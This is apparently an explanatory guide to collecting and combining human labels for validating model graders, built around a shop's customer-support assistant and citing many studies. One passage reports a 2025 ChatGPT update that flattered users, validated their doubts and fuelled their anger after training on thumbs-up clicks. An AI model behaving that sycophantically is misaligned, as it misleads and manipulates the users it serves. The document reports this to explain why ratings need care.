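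That comparison changed both the raters and the method, because WMT's crowdworkers scored each output out of 100 against a reference translation. In a fairer test, both groups used the same scale from 0 to 6. The professionals again ranked the human translations first and second, while the crowdworkers ranked them second and seventh of ten. The crowdworkers' averages for the ten entries ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11, so small errors could change the order. Some of the remaining difference may be noise, since each passage received three professional ratings but only one from the crowd.

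Crowdworkers also seemed to prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. One English-to-German entry was a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, but the crowdworkers ranked it fifth.

However, professional judgement was expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a ranking close to their full result would take 951 error-marked passages per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English. More crowd ratings may not be a substitute for teams that can't afford this, because averaging reduces random error but not a preference for literal wording that the raters share.

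### What users' ratings measure

The customers a support assistant serves can rate its replies, but their ratings reflect the whole experience. Someone who has just been denied a refund may click thumbs-down on a courteous reply.

People's expectations of a model also affect how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people complete three tasks with one of six models, after reading a page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Before using the model, people who had read the page overselling it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the page underselling it. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had used, with no clear effect of the description.

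The quality of the work barely predicted the *change* in each person's ratings (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on two questionnaires). Whether the model had met the person's expectations predicted it much more strongly (0.47 and 0.50), as did growth in the person's confidence. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because a model scored the work and its scores correlated only about 0.30 with human raters' scores, so a real link between quality and ratings would be hard to detect. The participants were also paid to rate a model overall, which differs from clicking a button under one reply. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding a model's identity from the people who rate it, or measuring their expectations and adjusting for them.

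User ratings have misled a large developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in the signals that train the model. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). It didn't say how much the clicks alone contributed.

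User feedback failed again when OpenAI used it to test the new model before release. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call". The lay raters in *What Users Cannot See* missed a similar problem. They rated friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend-style replies more often endorsed the writer's view of events.

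Clicks are still useful for finding replies to review. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The shop can send those replies to its annotators, who can tell whether the reply was rude or the customer disliked the policy. It also needs a random sample to estimate how often the assistant is rude, because the customers who click may not be typical.

### Annotators who paste in a model's answers

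Crowdworkers can also agree with each other because they asked the same chatbot. This is particularly damaging when a developer uses the labels to check a model-based grader, because the developer is then comparing one model with another. The grader may look accurate because both models make the same mistakes.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited 250 people in the summer of 2025 for surveys about drones and logged their typing, copying and pasting. They flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, people who pasted at least once per open-ended question, and people who admitted using a model. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing site. They had no way to confirm individual cases, but a gap this wide is hard to put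 down to flagging errors. (SummEval's crowdworkers also came from Mechanical Turk, but before chatbots were in wide use.)

Many researchers look for model-written answers using signs that may not work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed model-written answers, 28 counted unusually fast completion as a sign. Yet the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, though this difference could be chance. An odd open question about whom participants would like to have dinner with worked better. Of the 46 flagged participants, 16 named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153. Such signs will probably change with each generation of models.

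Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected model use to roughly 28%, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 participants they had asked not to use AI, compared with four of the 50 they had not asked. Those numbers are too small to prove that asking works, but the request is easy to add.

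Software that detects machine-written text helps mainly with the crudest cases. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) measured how often a detector rates a model-assisted response as more suspicious than a human one, so 0.5 is chance. The best detectors scored between about 0.8 and 0.93 on answers a model had written from scratch. They did worse on human answers a model had polished, and averaged only 0.61 when an AI agent imitated one person through a whole survey. Comparing all of a person's answers, for instance to see whether their lengths vary as much as people's usually do, raised that last figure to 0.75. Even then, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest people caught only 28% of the agents. A flag from such a detector may justify a conversation with an annotator, but not withholding pay.

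Pass-or-fail labels contain no text to inspect. For these, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators with each other after accounting for a model's own labels. Suppose the shop has a model label its replies and sets aside 100 that the model passed. Two honest annotators each fail 20 of these, including 15 that both fail, so they agree on 90 of the 100. If the shop instead compares their verdicts on different replies, they match about 68% of the time. The difference, 0.22, is their score, and it reflects what both people noticed and the model missed. An annotator who copied the model would pass all 100 and score zero, because they would match an honest colleague 80% of the time whether the replies were the same or different.

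The method works less well if the annotator used a very different model from the one the shop uses. It can also miss annotators who read each reply and blend their own view with the model's. The researchers tested it on simulated cheats rather than real ones.

### What to record about annotators

The shop chooses three experienced support agents from its own staff, because implied blame is easy to miss and 200 replies are few enough for them to handle. The manager keeps the final say on the definitions. The shop records this because anyone who later uses the labels will need to know it.

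| What to record | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Who the annotators are | Three support agents, each with at least two years in the job |
| Recruitment and pay | Volunteers from the staff, at their normal wage |
| Instructions | Version 2 of the definitions, with the date of each label |
| What they could see | The customer's message and the reply, but no colleague's label and no model's verdict |
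| Use of AI | Forbidden, with a log of pasted text that the agents have agreed to |
| Removed labels | None so far; any removal needs a written reason |

The log records pasting and window switching but not which other pages the agents visit. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that recording those pages may break legal or institutional rules. If the shop removes labels, Velutharambath and colleagues advise reporting the criteria and comparing the results with and without the removed labels, since imperfect filters also discard honest work.

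The shop also stores each agent's labels separately, under an anonymous identifier. Few public datasets do this in a usable way. Narayanan examined 13 resources that developers use to test graders and found that only SummEval allowed an item-by-item comparison of two panels. Several of the others had only one pool of annotators, and one published label counts without showing who gave each label. Two more, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, kept the three most similar ratings out of as many as five, which makes their annotators look more consistent than they were.

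## Combining several people's ratings into one reference label

The three agents have each graded all 200 replies, so the shop now has 600 verdicts. All three agents fail the same 20 replies and pass the same 130. They split on the other 50, with two agents failing 20 of them and only one failing the remaining 30. The shop needs a reference label for every reply, so it needs a rule for labeling those 50. Before choosing one, it should measure how much the agents agree.

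### Agreement beyond luck

Observed agreement is the chance that two verdicts match when the manager picks a reply at random, then picks two of its three verdicts at random. On the 150 unanimous replies, the verdicts always match. On each of the 50 split replies, only one of the three possible pairs matches. The observed agreement is therefore (150 + 50 × 1/3) / 200, or 0.83.

That sounds high, but most replies pass, so people clicking at random would often match too. The agents gave 130 fails in 600 verdicts, or 21.7%. Two random verdicts with that fail rate would both be fails 4.7% of the time and both be passes 61.4% of the time, so the agreement expected by luck is 0.66. A chance-corrected coefficient measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

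(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.833 − 0.661) / (1 − 0.661) = 0.51

On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. This calculation gives Fleiss' kappa. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have the same form but work with different kinds of data.

| Coefficient | Raters | Source of the expected agreement | Labels |
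|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two people label every item | Each person's own label frequencies | One category per item; a weighted version handles ordered categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | Every item has the same number of ratings, which can come from different people | Label frequencies pooled over everyone | One category per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of people, with gaps | Pooled frequencies, with a correction for small samples | Categories, ordered ratings, numbers or sets of labels |

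*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies, which matters when one annotator is stricter than another. Suppose one agent fails 30% of replies, another fails 10%, and they agree on 78%. Cohen's expected agreement is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, which gives a kappa of 0.35. Pooling their frequencies raises the expected agreement to 0.68 and lowers the coefficient to 0.31. Pooling penalises the difference in strictness, which Cohen's kappa builds into its expected agreement. The shop wants its agents to be equally strict, so pooling suits it better.

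Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.51 for the shop's data. Its advantages are that the shop could still calculate it if one agent skipped 40 replies, and that it can count some disagreements as worse than others. On a scale of 1 to 5, for example, people often square the gap between two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 3 against a 4.

The same flexibility helps when annotators may choose several labels, such as every fault in a reply. *Multi-Label Agreement* describes two options. One treats each fault as a separate yes-or-no question and combines the results. The other treats the whole set of faults as one value and defines a distance between sets. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of annotation errors, used alpha with a distance that gives partial credit when two sets overlap.

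All these coefficients depend on how common each label is. With the same observed agreement of 0.83, the shop's kappa would be 0.67 if half the verdicts were fails but only 0.07 if a tenth were. So if the assistant improves and rude replies become rare, kappa may fall even though the agents label as carefully as before. The shop should report the observed agreement and the fail rate alongside kappa.

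Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments that leave a part unstated. They all had the same guidelines, but Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches, and the paper attributes most of the variation to the make-up of the teams. The shop's 0.51 therefore describes these three agents using these definitions, and another trio might agree much more or much less. Merging the three categories into two also raised agreement in every batch, by 0.006 in one and 0.108 in another, so a good score can be partly due to an easier labelling task.

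### Rules for the 50 split replies

The shop can keep all three verdicts or reduce them to one in several ways.

| Rule | Replies failed, out of 200 | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 40 | Pass-or-fail labels from an odd number of people | A 2–1 fail looks as certain as a 3–0 fail |
| Median (the middle rating) | 40, because it matches the majority here | Ratings on a scale | It can ignore the one person who noticed the fault |
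| Discussion to consensus | Between 20 and 70 | Splits in which somebody overlooked a fact or a rule | The most senior or stubborn person may win |
| One expert's ruling on the splits | Between 20 and 70 | A house style that one person has the authority to decide | The expert's quirks settle the least clear cases |
| Full distribution | None; the average share of fail verdicts is 21.7% | Real differences in taste | Any yes-or-no decision still needs a threshold |

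Majority vote is the usual rule, and it gives the assistant a failure rate of 20%. A stricter shop might fail every reply that any agent failed, which would make the rate 35%. A more lenient one might fail only the replies that all three agents failed, which would make it 10%. The assistant is the same in each case, so the shop should choose its rule before it sees the results and report the rule with the failure rate.

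A label decided by a 2–1 vote is also fragile. If two-thirds of all agents like these would fail a certain reply, three agents chosen at random would still pass it by majority 26% of the time. Some of the shop's 2–1 labels would probably change if other colleagues had rated the replies.

For ratings on a scale, the median limits the effect of an extreme score. If three people rate a reply 1, 4 and 5, the median is 4, while the mean is 3.3. This helps if the 1 was a mistake, but it makes the label worse if that person was the only one who noticed an insult.

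Discussion works best when raters can find out which answer is right. In *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of model graders in software engineering, three authors applied a quality checklist separately and then discussed their differences to resolve them. This approach would suit the kettle reply. If two agents fail the reply and the third passes it, a colleague only has to point out that the widened definition of blame already covers requests for proof. But the shop must calculate agreement before anyone talks, because a second round can raise it considerably, as it did among the SummEval experts, who saw each other's first scores.

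An expert's ruling takes little time if it covers only the replies that the raters disagreed on. At a minute per reply, the manager could settle all 50 in less than an hour. This would miss any mistake that all three agents made, so it would be sensible to add a few replies they agreed on to the manager's list.

Keeping the full distribution means storing the share of people who failed each reply (1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0). Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judging with Confidence* that a grader should predict this share, because a single verdict doesn't show whether people split 50/50 or 80/20. Their argument relies on scoring rules that give a grader the best average score when it predicts the true share. Suppose two-thirds of people would fail a reply, and a grader's penalty is the squared gap between its prediction and one random person's verdict (1 for a fail, 0 for a pass). Predicting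 a certain fail gives an average penalty of 0.33, while predicting 0.67 gives 0.22, the lowest possible.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways to divide 50,000 labels when training a grader to pick the better of two answers. They used either 5,000 pairs with ten labels each or 50,000 pairs with one label each. For one open model, Gemma 2, the best single-label version agreed with the majority verdict on 87% of test pairs, and the best ten-label version agreed on 83%. The training methods also differed, so the spread of labels may not explain the whole gap. The labels came from another model playing assorted personas, so it's unclear whether the result holds for people. The shop still needs overlapping labels to measure agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* describes a common compromise, in which everyone labels the same items until agreement is established, then works on separate ones.

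Developers can keep both a summary and the detail behind it. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI asked members of the public for criteria for judging model responses. It released the full set, which includes conflicting criteria, and a core set of four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. The shop already stores each agent's verdicts separately, so it can do something similar by using the majority label for routine checks.

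### Error or taste?

How to combine ratings depends on why people disagree. Annotation projects have usually treated disagreement as noise and tried to reduce it. Plank (2022) objects in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that this assumes a single right answer and neglects genuine variation, which can arise when a judgement is subjective or several answers are plausible. On this view, a majority vote discards information about how people's judgements vary.

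Later work suggests that both views are partly right, often about the same dataset. *VariErr NLI* studied a task in which people decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators explained their labels, then judged whether their own and each other's labels made sense. Many labels failed this check, so some of the disagreement came from errors rather than differences of opinion. But the 500 items still had an average of 1.50 different labels each after the annotators checked their own work, and 1.28 after they checked each other's. The lower figure may understate the real variation, because peers can reject an unusual but defensible reading.

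The variation that remains may be hard to predict. *Who and What?* (2026) examined annotators' characteristics and the language of the items they labelled, and concluded that much of the variation may come from how individuals react to particular items, rather than from the annotators' characteristics or the items alone. If this holds for tone, the shop can't remove disagreements between its raters by recruiting a more balanced panel or dropping a few difficult replies.

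*From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a way to separate the causes. Its basic model divides the error in annotator *i*'s label for item *j* on occasion *t* into three parts:

error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here βⱼ is the difficulty of the item, ρᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendency, such as strictness, and σᵢⱼₜ is the variation between occasions, such as from tiredness. In an extended version, the true label can differ between annotators. We can't distinguish a lasting view from a passing mood with only one label per person for each item, so a test needs people to label some items twice.

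The shop could run such a test on 40 of its 50 split replies, dividing them at random into two groups of 20. After two weeks, the agents relabel the first group under the existing definitions, then the second under clarified definitions with new examples for the points on which they had differed. The first group is needed for comparison because the manager chose these replies for their split labels, so a second round would probably show more agreement by chance even if nothing had changed.

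If agents often reverse their own verdicts under the old definitions, their disagreements are largely noise, and more ratings per reply will help. If disagreements are resolved much more often under the new definitions, the rubric was vague. If each agent keeps giving the same verdict under both, their disagreement is a lasting difference of opinion that better wording won't resolve. With only 20 replies in each group, the shop can detect only large differences between the groups.

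Agents may agree under a sharper rule only because they are applying the manager's taste, so the shop should also ask them, "Would this reply have bothered you?" If they agree about the rule but not about this question, the rubric was vague and people's tastes also differ. Three agents can't show that the public is divided, so to find that out the shop would need to ask a sample of customers, and ask some of them twice.

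Before it runs the test, the shop should check that the agents aren't missing information. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes vague tasks, which rest on a poorly defined concept, from ambiguous ones, which give too little context. If the agents can't see whether the customer has already sent a photograph, they may disagree about whether asking for one is rude. In that case, the shop should show them the earlier messages rather than lengthen the rubric.

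The critiques may help explain why raters disagree. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), two annotators who gave the same kind of reason were very likely to choose the same label. If one agent fails a reply because it assigns blame and another passes it because it is short, they are probably using different criteria.

### When both verdicts are reasonable

A rater may think that "pass" and "fail" are both defensible for a reply, but the form accepts only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They distinguish a forced choice, the one rating a person gives when told to pick, from a response set, which contains every rating the person considers reasonable.

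Forcing raters to choose pass or fail can make the worse of two graders look better. Suppose that of 100 replies, 60 clearly pass, 20 clearly fail, and 20 could reasonably go either way. The agents are cautious and fail all 20 doubtful replies. Grader A gets every clear reply right but passes the doubtful ones, so it matches the agents on 80 replies. Grader B fails the doubtful ones too but gets ten clear replies wrong, so it matches them on 90. The shop would choose B, even though B gave ten indefensible verdicts and A gave none. A would deserve its lower score if the rubric had said that doubtful replies fail, but it didn't say how to grade them.

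The effect on a measurement can be large, as with toxicity. Suppose raters mark 20% of comments as toxic, and would also have accepted "toxic" for 30% of the comments they mark "not toxic". Then "toxic" is a reasonable rating for 44% of comments (20% plus 30% of the other 80%), more than twice the recorded share. A developer who wants to filter out anything that people could reasonably find toxic needs the larger figure, and a grader that perfectly reproduces the raters' forced choices would miss over half of these comments.

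Guerdan and colleagues compared validation using forced choices with validation using response sets on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with nine commercial models as graders. For each measure of agreement with people, they picked the grader that scored best, then checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a quality is. Graders picked using standard forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse than those picked using response sets. The typical loss was smaller, and sometimes both methods led to the same grader.

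The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When a model rated a summary as not fluent, the chance that it would also have accepted the positive rating ranged from 10% to 53% across models. One forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first on this task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate. These models are old, but newer ones could have the same problem because it comes from the form of the question.

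An important gap in the experiment is that the datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted the other rating. They tried a range of rates based on the models' behaviour. The losses grew as the rate rose, but the best forced-choice measure stayed close to the response-set measure until the rate reached about 20% to 30%. The rate for a tone task like the shop's is unknown.

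The remedies take little work, though. Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters how to resolve doubtful cases, or adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Comparisons between two outputs need a similar option. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a system for comparing models in which users can vote "both good" or "both bad" instead of naming a winner. Developers who already have forced-choice ratings may not need to redo them all, because 100 items with both kinds of rating recovered nearly all the benefit in the experiments. The shop could ask its agents to revisit 100 replies and mark every verdict they would accept.

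### How consistent people's preferences are

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, question whether human labels should be the standard. They built SAGE, a test that checks LLM judges for consistency without human labels. A judge compares every pair among six answers to a question, once in each order, and the main score is the share of pairs on which its two verdicts conflict.

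Twenty graduate students also took the test, on a sample of 50 questions. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when the answers all came from the same strong model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 general models, the rates were 7.2% and 25.0% on the full set of questions.

The model did better here, but the comparison isn't fair. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could repeat a remembered answer. The human figures therefore include disagreement between people, while the model was only compared with itself. A grader can also be perfectly consistent and wrong, for instance if it always prefers the longer answer.

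The same design affects SAGE's other measure, which detects circular preferences such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The students' verdicts contained many such circles, but these can form even when each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. If the first compares A with B, the second B with C and the third C with A, their verdicts form a circle.

SAGE is still useful evidence about reference labels, because developers often have only one person's vote on each comparison. When two answers are close in quality, a second person would disagree with the first about a third of the time. The repeated ratings of research ideas at Duke are more direct evidence that individual raters are inconsistent.

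### The ceiling that noise puts on a grader

Noise in human ratings also limits how well *any* grader can appear to perform. Let *y* be a panel's average rating of a reply, and let *t* be the average that an endless supply of similar raters would give it. The difference between them is noise, which by assumption has nothing to do with *t*. The covariance of *t* and *y* is then simply the variance of *t*, so a perfect grader, one that always returned *t*, would correlate with the panel at

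Var(*t*) / √(Var(*t*) × Var(*y*)) = √(Var(*t*) / Var(*y*))

The fraction under the last root is the panel's reliability, the share of the variation in its ratings that isn't noise. A grader's highest expected correlation is the square root of that reliability.

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, shows how to estimate the ceiling from a single round of ratings, and recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each. The shop has 200 replies with three verdicts each, so it just meets the minimum number of ratings per item. The share of agents who fail a reply has a variance of 0.115 across the replies. Noise accounts for 0.028 of this, calculated by dividing the variance among each reply's three verdicts by three and averaging over all the replies. The remaining 0.087 is the variance of *t*, so the reliability is 0.087 / 0.115 = 0.76, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.87.

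If the estimate is sound, its square should match the correlation between two independent panels. Cumlin found no public dataset that people had rated twice, so he split the raters of each of four datasets into two halves. The squared estimates were 0.80, 0.73, 0.26 and 0.50, and the actual correlations between the halves were 0.80, 0.73, 0.30 and 0.50.

Averaging the ratings of more people raises the ceiling. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *n* raters has reliability *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), and the ceiling is the square root of that. For pass-or-fail labels, Fleiss' kappa approximates *r* well. With the shop's kappa of 0.51, the ceiling is 0.71 for one agent, 0.87 for three and 0.92 for five. A value near 0.5 isn't unusual for subjective judgements. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports single-rater reliabilities of 0.49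 to 0.55 on three criteria, such as whether a response preserved nuance.

Where individuals agree less, the number of raters matters far more. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used people's ratings of how safe streets looked in photographs. The estimated ceiling on a model's correlation with those ratings was 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. The paper's model reached 0.262, against a ceiling of 0.737 for the ratings it had. Noisy labels therefore explain part of the low score, but most of the shortfall comes from the model.

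Developers sometimes use the agreement between two people as the ceiling instead. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that this is usually too low, because each person's scores contain more noise than an average does. Two of the shop's agents correlate at about 0.51, well below the ceiling of 0.87. A new agent of the same kind would correlate with the panel's average at about √(0.51 × 0.76) = 0.62. The gap can be even wider with a large panel. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored language learners' fluency. The ceiling was about 0.99, but the paper gives a single rater's correlation with the consensus as 0.62, with a median of 0.73. A grader that correlated with the consensus at 0.80 would beat both figures but still be well short of the ceiling.

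The ceiling is an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model graders with workers' ratings of tasks from their own occupations. The average rating for an occupation had a reliability of only 0.093, which implies a ceiling of about 0.30. But given the uncertainty in that reliability, the ceiling could be anywhere from roughly 0.14 to 0.40, and the calculation mixes disagreement between workers with differences between the tasks they rated. The paper warns against treating the figure as a universal limit.

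A grader can also exceed the ceiling. The formula counts each agent's personal reactions as noise, but a grader tuned on the same three agents may learn to predict them. It would then match this panel better than a perfect judge of *t* would, but do worse if the shop replaced an agent. Blind spots that all three agents share make the estimated ceiling too high, because the formula doesn't count them as noise. If none of the agents notices sarcasm, a grader could come close to 0.87 and still pass every sarcastic reply.

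## Building a grader from the labels

The three support agents can't read every reply the assistant sends, so the shop wants a grader that applies their standard to the rest. It has a majority label for each of 200 replies, and 40 of those labels are fails. It has to use these labels both to build the grader and to test it.

### Writing the grader's prompt

The shop builds a separate grader for each of its three criteria, because if one grader judged tone as a whole, a wrong "fail" would not show which definition it had misapplied. OpenAI does the same in its leasing example, with one grader for formatting and another for whether the tour times offered are actually available.

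Separate graders take three model calls per reply instead of one, and their mistakes add up. A reply fails for tone if it fails any criterion, so three graders that each wrongly fail 5% of good replies would together fail about 14% of them, if their mistakes are independent.

| Part of the prompt | What the blame grader receives |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this reply blame the customer? Ignore its accuracy, cheerfulness and length |
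| Definition | The shop's current wording, including the rule about requests for proof |
| Context | The customer's message and any earlier messages |
| Examples | Two failing replies with critiques, two passing replies, and the ruling on the courier and the neighbour |
| Answer | One sentence that quotes the relevant words, then "blames", "doesn't blame" or "cannot assess" |

The names of the answers matter because a model is less likely to reverse a label such as "blames" than a number. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of online-shopping conversations in which three people had rated each chatbot reply from 1 to 5, where 5 meant *no* toxicity. With a short rubric, the open model Llama 3.1 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.54 with the average human rating. Reversing its scores raised this to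 0.39, so the model had partly read the scale backwards. With the longer guideline written for the human annotators, alpha rose to 0.64 without any reversal. That guideline improved all four models' agreement with humans on toxicity, but had mixed effects on bias and personalisation.

General-purpose criteria do little to improve a grader's agreement with people. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five graders a rubric with headings such as relevance and clarity, and their agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons changed by between −1 and +2.2 percentage points. If the shop's rubric does better, it will probably be because it contains rules that a model couldn't infer, such as the one about requests for proof.

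The evidence on labelled examples conflicts. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) describes a grader for an assistant that chemists use at AstraZeneca. Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised the grader's alignment with five experts from 0.80 to 0.86, on a measure that gives half credit for a near miss. The test had only 10 questions with four criteria each, so five scores moving one step closer to the experts' would account for the whole gain.

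Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, found the opposite with a much smaller model. When they added four labelled examples, the model wrongly passed 17 of 52 failed transcripts instead of 9. The stronger model may make better use of examples, but the tasks also differed, so the shop should test its graders with and without examples.

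The grader should receive the correct answer if there is one. OpenAI's tour-time grader compares the assistant's offer with the availability stored in the dataset. Granqvist and colleagues wrote a note for each question on what a good answer should include, which seems to have made their grader rather literal. The grader was stricter than the experts in all seven cases where they disagreed about completeness, and in four of these it deducted marks because a table lacked one column. In two of those four, an annotator also noted the missing column but still called the answer complete.

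Tone has no correct answer to give a grader, and graders are less consistent without one. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate single responses ten times each. Even the most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, and some models gave even the worse response in a pair an average of 7 to 8 out of 10.

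Their main remedy uses the probability *p*(*k*) that the model assigns to each rating *k* before it picks one:

score = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*)

A model that gives 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8 then scores 7.4 every time, rather than 7 on some runs and 8 on others. A similar method uses the probability that the model answers "yes" to a question such as "is this response good?". These two methods improved average accuracy at picking the better of two responses by up to five percentage points. The shop could use the probability of "blames" in the same way, if its model provider makes probabilities available.

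The prompt puts the reason before the verdict because a language model writes text in order, so a reason written after the verdict can't affect it. In Soumik's experiment, requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 65.2%, but the other four graders gained two points or less. Many newer models reason before they answer anyway, so the instruction may matter less for them.

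"Cannot assess" is for replies that the grader lacks the information to judge, perhaps because an earlier message is missing. Without this option the grader has to guess, and nobody can tell its guesses from its other verdicts. A criterion may also not apply, as when the AstraZeneca assistant correctly refused a dangerous request and the grader gave it a low completeness score because the answer contained none of the expected information. The shop sends every "cannot assess" reply to a person and counts these replies, because a grader that declined to judge all the hard replies would look very accurate on the rest.

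### Dividing the labels

OpenAI recommends using about 20% of the labelled outputs as a source of examples for the prompt, 40% for tuning the grader, and 40% as a held-out set for one final check. The sets must not overlap, because a grader that has a reply's label in its prompt can copy that label. If the shop changes the prompt after seeing the held-out results, the held-out set becomes another tuning set.

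The agents' critiques show which criteria caused the 40 fails, and the manager settles the few cases where two agents failed a reply for different reasons. Four replies fail on two criteria.

| | Examples | Tuning | Held-out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 40 | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| Fail for tone | 8 | 16 | 16 | 40 |
| Blaming the customer | 4 | 7 | 7 | 18 |
| False cheerfulness | 3 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
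| Needless length | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

The set has 200 labels, but the final check of the blame grader depends on only seven failing replies. One extra miss lowers its sensitivity, the share of replies humans failed that the grader also fails, by 14 points. The estimate is still imprecise for tone as a whole, where catching 13 of the 16 fails gives a sensitivity of 81%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 57% to 93%.

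The shop divides passes and fails separately to get these even numbers. A plain random draw could easily have put 11 fails in the held-out set, or 21. The shop also keeps near-identical replies in the same set, since a grader tuned on one copy would have an unfair advantage on the other. Quinn and colleagues similarly kept all attempts at the same task together.

More failing replies would help most. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) had a similar shortage because the models it studied made few errors. A draft grader scored the outputs first, and a sample weighted towards low scores was then labelled by hand. The shop could do the same with unlabelled replies, although a draft grader will mostly find the kinds of failure it can already recognise. Replies that customers marked thumbs-down could supply some of the other kinds,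 but the shop still has to estimate the assistant's failure rate from a random sample.

### Revising the prompt by hand

The simplest way to fit a grader to the labels is to run it on the tuning replies and read every reply where the two disagree. If the blame grader fails "The courier left the parcel with the neighbour you named", a case the pilot already settled, the manager can make that ruling more prominent. If the grader passes a demand for a photograph because the reply contains "please", the manager needs to add to the definition that politeness doesn't cancel the implication.

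Errors that all lean one way suggest that a definition is too strict or too loose, while scattered errors may have no common cause to fix. Besides being too strict on completeness, the AstraZeneca grader was more generous than the experts on structural clarity in all four cases where they differed. Its definition of clarity excluded content, so it even rated an output that contained only an error message as clear.

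Some disagreements will turn out to be mistakes in the human labels. But if the manager corrects labels only where the grader and the agents disagreed, agreement will rise even if the grader hasn't improved, because the mistakes they share stay hidden. The manager should therefore also review some replies on which they agreed, without knowing which are which.

Tuning can also go wrong in a way that shows up only on fresh labels. Kochelka and colleagues had models turn structured facts into sentences in four languages, and needed a grader to rate from 1 to 5 how faithful each text was to the facts. They labelled 540 texts and repeatedly revised the grader's prompt, using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, until the grader's ratings agreed more closely with their labels. Then they froze the prompt, labelled 108 new texts, and tried it with other models. The table gives each grader's weighted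 kappa with the human labels.

| Grader | 540 tuning texts | 108 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 |
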